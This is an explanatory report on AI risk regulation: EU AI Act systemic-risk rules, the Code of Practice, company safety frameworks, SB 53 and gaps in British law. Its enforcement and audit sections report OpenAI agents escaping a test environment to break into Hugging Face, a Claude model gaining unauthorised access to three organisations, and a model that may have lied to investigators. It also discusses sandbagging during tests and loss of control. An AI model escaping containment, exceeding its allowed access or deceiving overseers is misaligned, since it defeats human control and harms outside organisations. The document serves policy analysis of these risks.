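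Experts can instead rate such harms on a scale of severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at each level, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years. The ten areas of harm included democratic norms, civil rights and privacy, which participants could rate without assigning them a monetary value. The disadvantage is that a rating need not specify how the harm would come about. Two experts who disagree about the damage to democratic norms may have different events in mind, so better data might not settle the matter the way it could for a disagreement about the number of ransomware groups.

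When analysts know little about a risk, they can avoid giving a single figure. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving a range of probabilities and a judgement of how strong the underlying knowledge is. For example, a ministry considering an AI tutor for schools might learn that the chance of a serious decline in pupils' writing is between 10% and 40%, and that the evidence is weak. It would then have a reason to run a trial before buying the tutor for every school.

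*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot assign probabilities to events they cannot describe. Even a wide range of estimates therefore cannot cover harms that nobody has listed. This gap is probably larger for social harms than for cyberattacks, because analysts have more past cyberattacks to learn from.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express risk estimates in words, as scores or as probabilities.

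## What must developers assess under European Union law?

Developers who follow the Code of Practice may choose how to express a risk estimate, but EU law determines which models need one and which risks it must cover. The main law, the AI Act of 2024, requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them and imposes further duties on developers of models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than economists do, so developers may not have to assess some harms that everyday use can cause.

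### The definition in Article 3(65)

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet four conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, meaning business across the EU.
- That impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
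- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the firms that build on the model and then to their customers.

The risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon fits this definition well. Only the strongest models can help much, an attack could disrupt the whole European economy, and any product that uses the model might give the same help.

The AI tutor for schools is a harder case. Suppose it leaves a million pupils unable to solve problems on their own. The harm to society is foreseeable, and it spreads from the developer through the ministry's product to the pupils. Its effect on the market is less certain, because employers might not notice for years. The main obstacle is the first condition, that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A much weaker model can also do a pupil's homework, so the developer could argue that dependence does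 not meet this condition. The ministry could reply that a better tutor causes more dependence, but a risk that grows with capability is not obviously "specific" to the most advanced capabilities. Wide reach is not enough, because a risk has to meet all four conditions.

### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 51, a model comes under the stricter rules if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Suppose the tutor runs on a hypothetical model called Heron, which has 200 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens:

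6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Heron is above the threshold. If it had been trained on 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 0.96 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would not apply, although the model might be almost as capable and just as many pupils might use it.

The developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of Heron reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that Heron lacks high-impact capabilities despite its training compute, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria for designation include the model's size, its test results and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market because of its reach if at least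 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it.

Hacker and colleagues note that more efficient training has made compute a less reliable sign of capability, and that the threshold was already under review. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable.

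### Heron under the Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns these duties into ten commitments. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act, and developers that do not sign it must show compliance in another way. Suppose Heron's developer signs it.

The developer first writes a framework, its general policy for managing systemic risk. The framework describes when the developer will run quick tests during training, which levels of capability call for more safeguards, and when it expects a model to reach the next level. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release Heron on 1 June, it must approve the framework by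 29 March. Within five business days of approval, it must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year after release.

Next, the developer identifies Heron's systemic risks. The Code requires every signatory to assess four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model makes such weapons easier to obtain or more destructive, or contributes to an accident.
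- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer writes scenarios for each risk, such as a criminal without technical training using Heron to attack a hospital. To analyse them, it gathers evidence from research, incident databases and experts, tests the model, traces the path from model to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The testers must draw out Heron's abilities at least as well as a real attacker could, and check that it does not perform below those abilities during tests. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Independent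 outside testers must also evaluate the model, unless the developer cannot find anyone qualified or Heron is no riskier than a model that already counts as safe.

The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four required risks, it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that Heron has not reached, and it adds a safety margin. Suppose the developer requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 50% of a set of expert hacking tasks. Heron solves 42%, but the developer adds a margin of 10 points because testers may have missed some of Heron's ability and later improvements may increase it. The adjusted score is 52%, so Heron needs the stronger safeguards.

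Two companies can follow the same procedure and accept different amounts of risk, because the Code sets neither the 50% threshold nor the 10-point margin. A rival that chose a 60% threshold and a 5-point margin could release an identical model without those safeguards. Both developers would have to justify their choices, and the AI Office could question them.

If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. It could filter requests for help with hacking, train Heron to refuse them, or limit early access to vetted customers. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The developer must also protect Heron from theft by attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This duty does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download,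 since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

By the time of release, the developer gives the AI Office a model report. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. It also contains the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the developer acts in good faith and submits an interim report, the full one may come up to 15 business days late. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release Heron. It generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The developer publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code also requires the developer to assign responsibility for these tasks among its managers and staff.

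After release, the developer monitors how people use Heron and reports serious incidents. The time allowed for the first report starts on the day the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that Heron was involved.

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
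| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These deadlines suit a cyberattack better than a gradual loss of skill, which may never produce a specific incident to report.

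### How other risks can enter

The Code also requires developers to consider risks beyond the four mandatory ones and list them under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. They also include sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent, which makes the Grok case relevant.

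The developer then decides which risks on the list are systemic. The Code treats three parts of the legal definition as essential: the link to high-impact capabilities, the effect on the market and the spread along the value chain. Other features can support the classification, such as how quickly the risk spreads, whether it sets off further harm and how hard it is to reverse. The developer also considers possible sources of risk, including the number of users, interactions with other AI systems and the vulnerability of the society where the model is released. If a risk qualifies, the developer must analyse it as fully as the four required risks, but may use something other than capability levels to judge whether it is acceptable.

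Heron's developer would probably list pupils' dependence as a possible risk to society. It could then drop the risk from the assessment because weaker models cause dependence too. But it must describe in the model report how it identified risks, so the AI Office could object. Harmful manipulation might not cover the effects of everyday use either. The Code describes it as "strategic distortion", which fits a campaign to influence an election better than a chatbot that flatters people because they like being flattered.

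The AI Office and the scientific panel can also alert developers to risks, and signatories must take this information into account. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel discussed its first areas of work on 23 November 2026. These included harmful manipulation and "socio-technical risks" as well as weapons, cyber risk and loss of control. The panel may therefore give social harms more attention than they get in the list of four.

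Samwald and colleagues base the short list on the Code's general criteria for systemic risk and on the "international approaches" that the drafters are supposed to take into account under the AI Act. Recital 110, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, describes these approaches and mentions weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. International practice is therefore a better explanation for including the four risks than for leaving out bias and privacy.

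There is also a practical argument for a short list. Developers have tests for hacking and for dangerous knowledge of biology, and they can choose safeguards based on the scores, but nobody has a comparable test for a loss of public trust. If every developer had to produce a full estimate of every conceivable social harm, many of the figures would be guesses. But a harm that is hard to measure may still be large, and developers have less reason to improve the measurements if they can leave the harm out.

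### Does the law cover the wrong models?

Hacker and colleagues object to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false statements should count only when a leading model causes them. A small model that thousands of employers use to screen applicants could exclude more people than a powerful model with few users, yet a compute threshold can miss the small model and include the powerful one. The threshold also reveals little about how models interact, although research on finance has long treated connections between institutions as central to systemic risk.

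Their other main objection is to the focus on markets. Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights, but on a literal reading a violation counts only if it significantly affects the Union market. Suppose a model wrongly marks members of a small minority as likely criminals. The violation could be severe and widespread within that group but have little effect on European business. A regulator could read "market" broadly enough to include such a case, but the developer would have grounds to object.

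A defender of the Act can answer that other parts of it deal with discrimination. Separate rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Certain deployers will also have to assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, but only from 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It makes sense to give responsibility for these harms to the people who know how a system will operate, since the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use.

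That answer is weakest for monoculture, because employers that each assess only their own hiring software cannot tell how much its biases overlap with those of other employers' software. If the model behind the software is below the threshold for systemic risk, Article 55 does not require its developer to look for the overlap.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets rules on systemic risk for online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about one resident in ten. These services must assess four kinds of risk: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, damage to public debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. Even a simple recommendation system can create all of these risks, and services must assess harm to fundamental rights whether or not it affects the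 market.

For these reasons, Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, but they also review several of its weaknesses. The DSA lists risks without defining what makes them systemic, which leaves room for political pressure and for negotiation between platforms and regulators. It can also be unclear whether a company should assess a whole platform, its recommendation system or its advertising system. Where the DSA and the AI Act overlap, a company may have to assess the same risk twice.

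The school tutor would almost certainly fall outside the DSA because it has only a million users and is neither a search engine nor a platform where people publish material. The AI Act would cover the model behind it, but only because Heron's training used enough compute.

The Commission investigated Grok's image editing under the DSA, asking whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. This question was suitable because the platform had greatly increased the harm. But the DSA would not have applied in the same way if xAI had offered the model only through other firms' small apps.

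Hacker and colleagues argue that both laws overlook discrimination at scale, large-scale false statements and interactions between AI agents. The Code of Practice partly closes this gap for the most advanced models by including discrimination, models' tendency to invent facts and interactions with other systems among the things a developer should consider. The developer still decides whether these issues amount to a systemic risk.

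### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, and require developers to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The limit is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover of €200 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion.

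The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, had found supervision very cooperative until then, but the new requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models.

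Two incidents that summer had made the questions about safety more pressing. During tests at OpenAI in July, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, examined the OpenAI incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. It also thought the company had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Hugging Face break-in therefore involved two of the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess, loss of control and cyber offence.

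Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. The scientific panel contributed some of these questions. Uuk reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

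The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, have called on EU leaders to ensure that the AI Office uses all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. They argue that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU needs to be able to verify.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

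Any case would face a dispute over the Act's scope. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents that began in tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, gives the Commission some support. Its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The exemption would be harder to invoke if the model under test was already on the market. If it does apply, the AI Office may be unable to penalise a developer whose agent escapes from a laboratory, even when the agent attacks an outside organisation.

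## What do company safety policies and laws outside the EU require?

The leading AI developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. These are published policies on how a developer assesses severe risks and what it does when it finds them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks became a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. The company policies and the American laws both focus on sudden catastrophes, so they leave out most of the slower harms of everyday use.

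### How a capability threshold works

A typical framework consists of if-then rules. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that could lead to severe harm, then the developer must apply further safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, applies this to cyberattacks as follows:

1. Google defines a "critical capability level". A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale.
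2. Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, testers measure how close it is to that level. They try to give it the tools and computing power that people will probably combine with it later.
3. An "alert threshold" warns staff that the model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. They then draw up a response plan, which can include monitoring accounts, checking users' identities and protecting the model from theft.
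4. If the model reaches the critical level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Google releases the model only if an internal body accepts the remaining risk.

Google treats a model as acceptable if it falls below all of the company's capability thresholds, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. This reasoning is reasonable for biological weapons, which few people can make without expert help, but it would be a poor reason to approve an AI tutor for a million pupils, since even a weak model can make pupils dependent on it.

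### Three companies' thresholds

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover partly different risks from Google's policy. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its framework was still the foundation of its approach.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for new weapons | Two thresholds | One critical level and a lower one for less severe harm; both include nuclear and radiological weapons |
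| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Two thresholds | One critical level |
| AI that speeds up AI research | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two critical levels |
| Models that undermine human control | One threshold | Research topic without a threshold | One lower level |
| Large-scale manipulation | None | None | One critical level, still exploratory |

OpenAI calls its two thresholds High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

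The threshold for AI research is especially hard to measure. An Anthropic model reaches it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is probably doubling the speed of progress. If researchers would normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year, double speed means two years' progress in one, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic specified in July that the threshold does not apply if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, so AI could be doing much of the research without triggering the rule. Even before that change, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached the earlier research threshold.

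At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members. OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee can overrule the leadership. Google refers only to the "appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this section as thin and the framework as too dependent on internal judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI name the decision-makers, but they too leave the decision to people inside the company that wants to release the model.

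### What happens if a competitor does less

AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google also considers rival models when it assesses a release, reasoning that its own model probably adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available.

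An example shows the weakness of this reasoning. Suppose that one unprotected model enables 30 criminal groups to carry out attacks, and each further unprotected model enables one more. If four more developers release unprotected models, each can truthfully say that its release adds only one group, but the total rises to 34. It might have been 5 if all five developers had protected their models.

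Anthropic also allows arguments about added risk, but it promises to acknowledge when the total risk is high. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

### Anthropic's change on unilateral pauses

Anthropic made a stronger promise in its earlier policy, which was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

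Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, and now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe.

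Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, and only for models that reach the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if the race is close and one of those competitors cannot make such a case.

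That is the case in which a unilateral pause would have the greatest downsides, and in which critics most wanted a binding promise. In November 2026, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, anticipated anger over the decision but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

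Anthropic's argument is strongest if a pause would only send its customers and researchers to less careful firms, and weaker if it would prompt governments to act or rivals to follow. Anthropic offers no estimate of either effect. The company can still choose to pause, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by its chief executive, Amodei, explains that it delayed training its next model in November. But Anthropic never promised to pause, so outsiders cannot hold it to doing so.

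### The harms these policies leave out

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for job losses, discrimination, loss of skills, monoculture or declining trust in information. Anthropic and Google refer to other policies and research for risks outside their frameworks. Slow harms rarely meet OpenAI's selection criteria. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A gradual loss of writing skills, for example, may be severe, but nobody has a good test for it, and society might be able to reverse it.

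The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it no longer fitted the criteria. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but denies that this excuses the developer. A company that stops tracking this ability is less likely to notice when a model acquires it.

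If-then rules are hard to write for social harms. Monoculture depends on how many organisations use a model, so no level of ability marks where it begins. But a threshold can also refer to use. Anthropic's threshold for models that might undermine human control already depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access. A developer could similarly promise to study whether employers reject the same people once its model screens, say, a tenth of a country's job applicants. None of the three frameworks contains such a rule.

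### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

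The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
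- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

These figures are far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, but the words "single incident" exclude most systemic harm. If a popular model's wrong medical advice killed one person in each of 500 towns, the deaths would total ten times the required number but would be 500 separate incidents. Ordinary bad advice is also not on the list. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with EU law that found a similar gap in incident reporting, which has no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report.

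A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. It must also publish a report before it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

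The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest firms.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the act. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. This approach provides information for later laws without setting rules that may soon be out of date. However, the act sets no maximum level of acceptable risk, so a company can lower its chance of violating its own framework by promising little in it.

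A company's legally enforceable framework may also differ from its better-known voluntary policy. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and EU law, and kept practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. The more ambitious promises may therefore be harder to enforce.

### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

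New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the Carnegie report, Illinois also has a framework inspired by SB 53.

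Congress could override all three laws through pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. According to the Carnegie report, California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026, and the federal government had not yet settled its own approach.

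Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. This argument has some force, but less where states copy one another's laws. A federal law could impose stricter duties than California's. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would have only their voluntary policies and general law to follow.

### Does the compute threshold cover the right models?

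Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says this count includes training after a model's initial stage (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts that training, so Anthropic's figure is comparable to the law's.

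If even one of Anthropic's models exceeds the threshold, the act covers Anthropic as a developer. But the company must publish a report before release only for models above the threshold, so it could release a smaller, equally capable model without one. A developer whose models were all efficient enough to stay below the threshold would have no duties under the act. Training Heron, the hypothetical model behind the school tutor, took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for the EU's stricter rules to apply but only 12% of California's threshold.

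Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also blamed the current threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A lower threshold might not have been enough to include it, because most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death or injury, and the break-in involved neither.

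A lower threshold would also go out of date. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, so dividing the threshold by ten would gain regulators only about two years. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

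Regulators also have difficulty checking which developers are above the compute threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest figure in its database. Our World in Data reports that Epoch has no figure for about half of notable models. Many of these are the newest leading models. McCandlish says that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used for Claude.

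Compute still has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training begins. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan supports shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns in later training. A law could combine a low compute threshold with capability tests and the number of users. This would cover more of the models that the law should cover, but someone would have to run the tests and decide which results matter.

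### Ten gaps in British law

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models, but it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and is not a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of the House of Commons, identifies ten gaps:

1. No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds.
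2. No statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, containment and internal use before release.
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory incident reporting.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models, which anyone can download.
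9. Inadequate liability and redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

A British copy of California's SB 53 would help with incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It would not give ministers the power to stop a release, and it would not settle how much risk is acceptable. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide the acceptable level of risk. The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which could cover more than catastrophes if Parliament defined harm broadly. The government does not have to accept these proposals, and most developers of the leading models are based in the United States or China, outside Britain's direct jurisdiction.

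### Twenty jurisdictions that rely on other countries' models

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22% of provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none of them legally required developers to evaluate their models. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers.

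Nearly all the bodies these jurisdictions set up to evaluate AI lack the power to act on their findings. The prohibitions address how people use a system almost four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually can't enforce them until harm has occurred.

These countries may still benefit from rules made elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that they will benefit little, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full risk documents only to European customers. They also cite the opposing view that the Code of Practice's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much. A ministry outside Europe that bought the school tutor might then get Heron's built-in safeguards against helping with cyberattacks but still lack the documents it needs to judge the model's effects on its own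 schools.

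## Can outsiders check a developer's risk assessment?

A ministry that buys an AI tutor without the developer's risk documents has to take the developer's word that the model is safe. Even with the documents, it would need someone who could repeat the developer's tests. Government institutes and a few private evaluators do this for leading models, but mostly with the developer's permission, and a model can pass their tests and still be dangerous.

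### What an assessor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, assessors can only send the model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also examine its internal workings and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers documents, such as records of the training data and the developer's test results.

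Suppose Heron's developer reports that the model solves 42% of a set of expert hacking tasks. An assessor with black-box access can repeat the tasks, but Heron may refuse some it could solve. White-box access would let the assessor train away those refusals and measure its ability without them. Documents could show whether the tasks were in the training data, and why the developer chose a threshold of 50% and a safety margin of 10 points.

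Developers decide what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Even full access may not reveal these choices to outsiders. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that nothing compels developers to disclose them as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without prescribing them.

Assessors also need enough time and the freedom to publish. If a developer can block unfavourable reports, the public sees only the favourable ones and cannot tell how many were blocked.

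In the United States, developers largely choose whether to give outsiders access to their models. Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to share unreleased models with the Commerce Department's testing centre. A June executive order asks developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December. These pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation,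 while the EU's AI Office can demand access by law.

The Hugging Face break-in led to an unusually deep outside inquiry. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,200 OpenAI agents and more than 70,000 messages between them. Reading every message, at one minute each, would have taken one person about 29 working weeks. METR took six days because it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

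### What developers disclose

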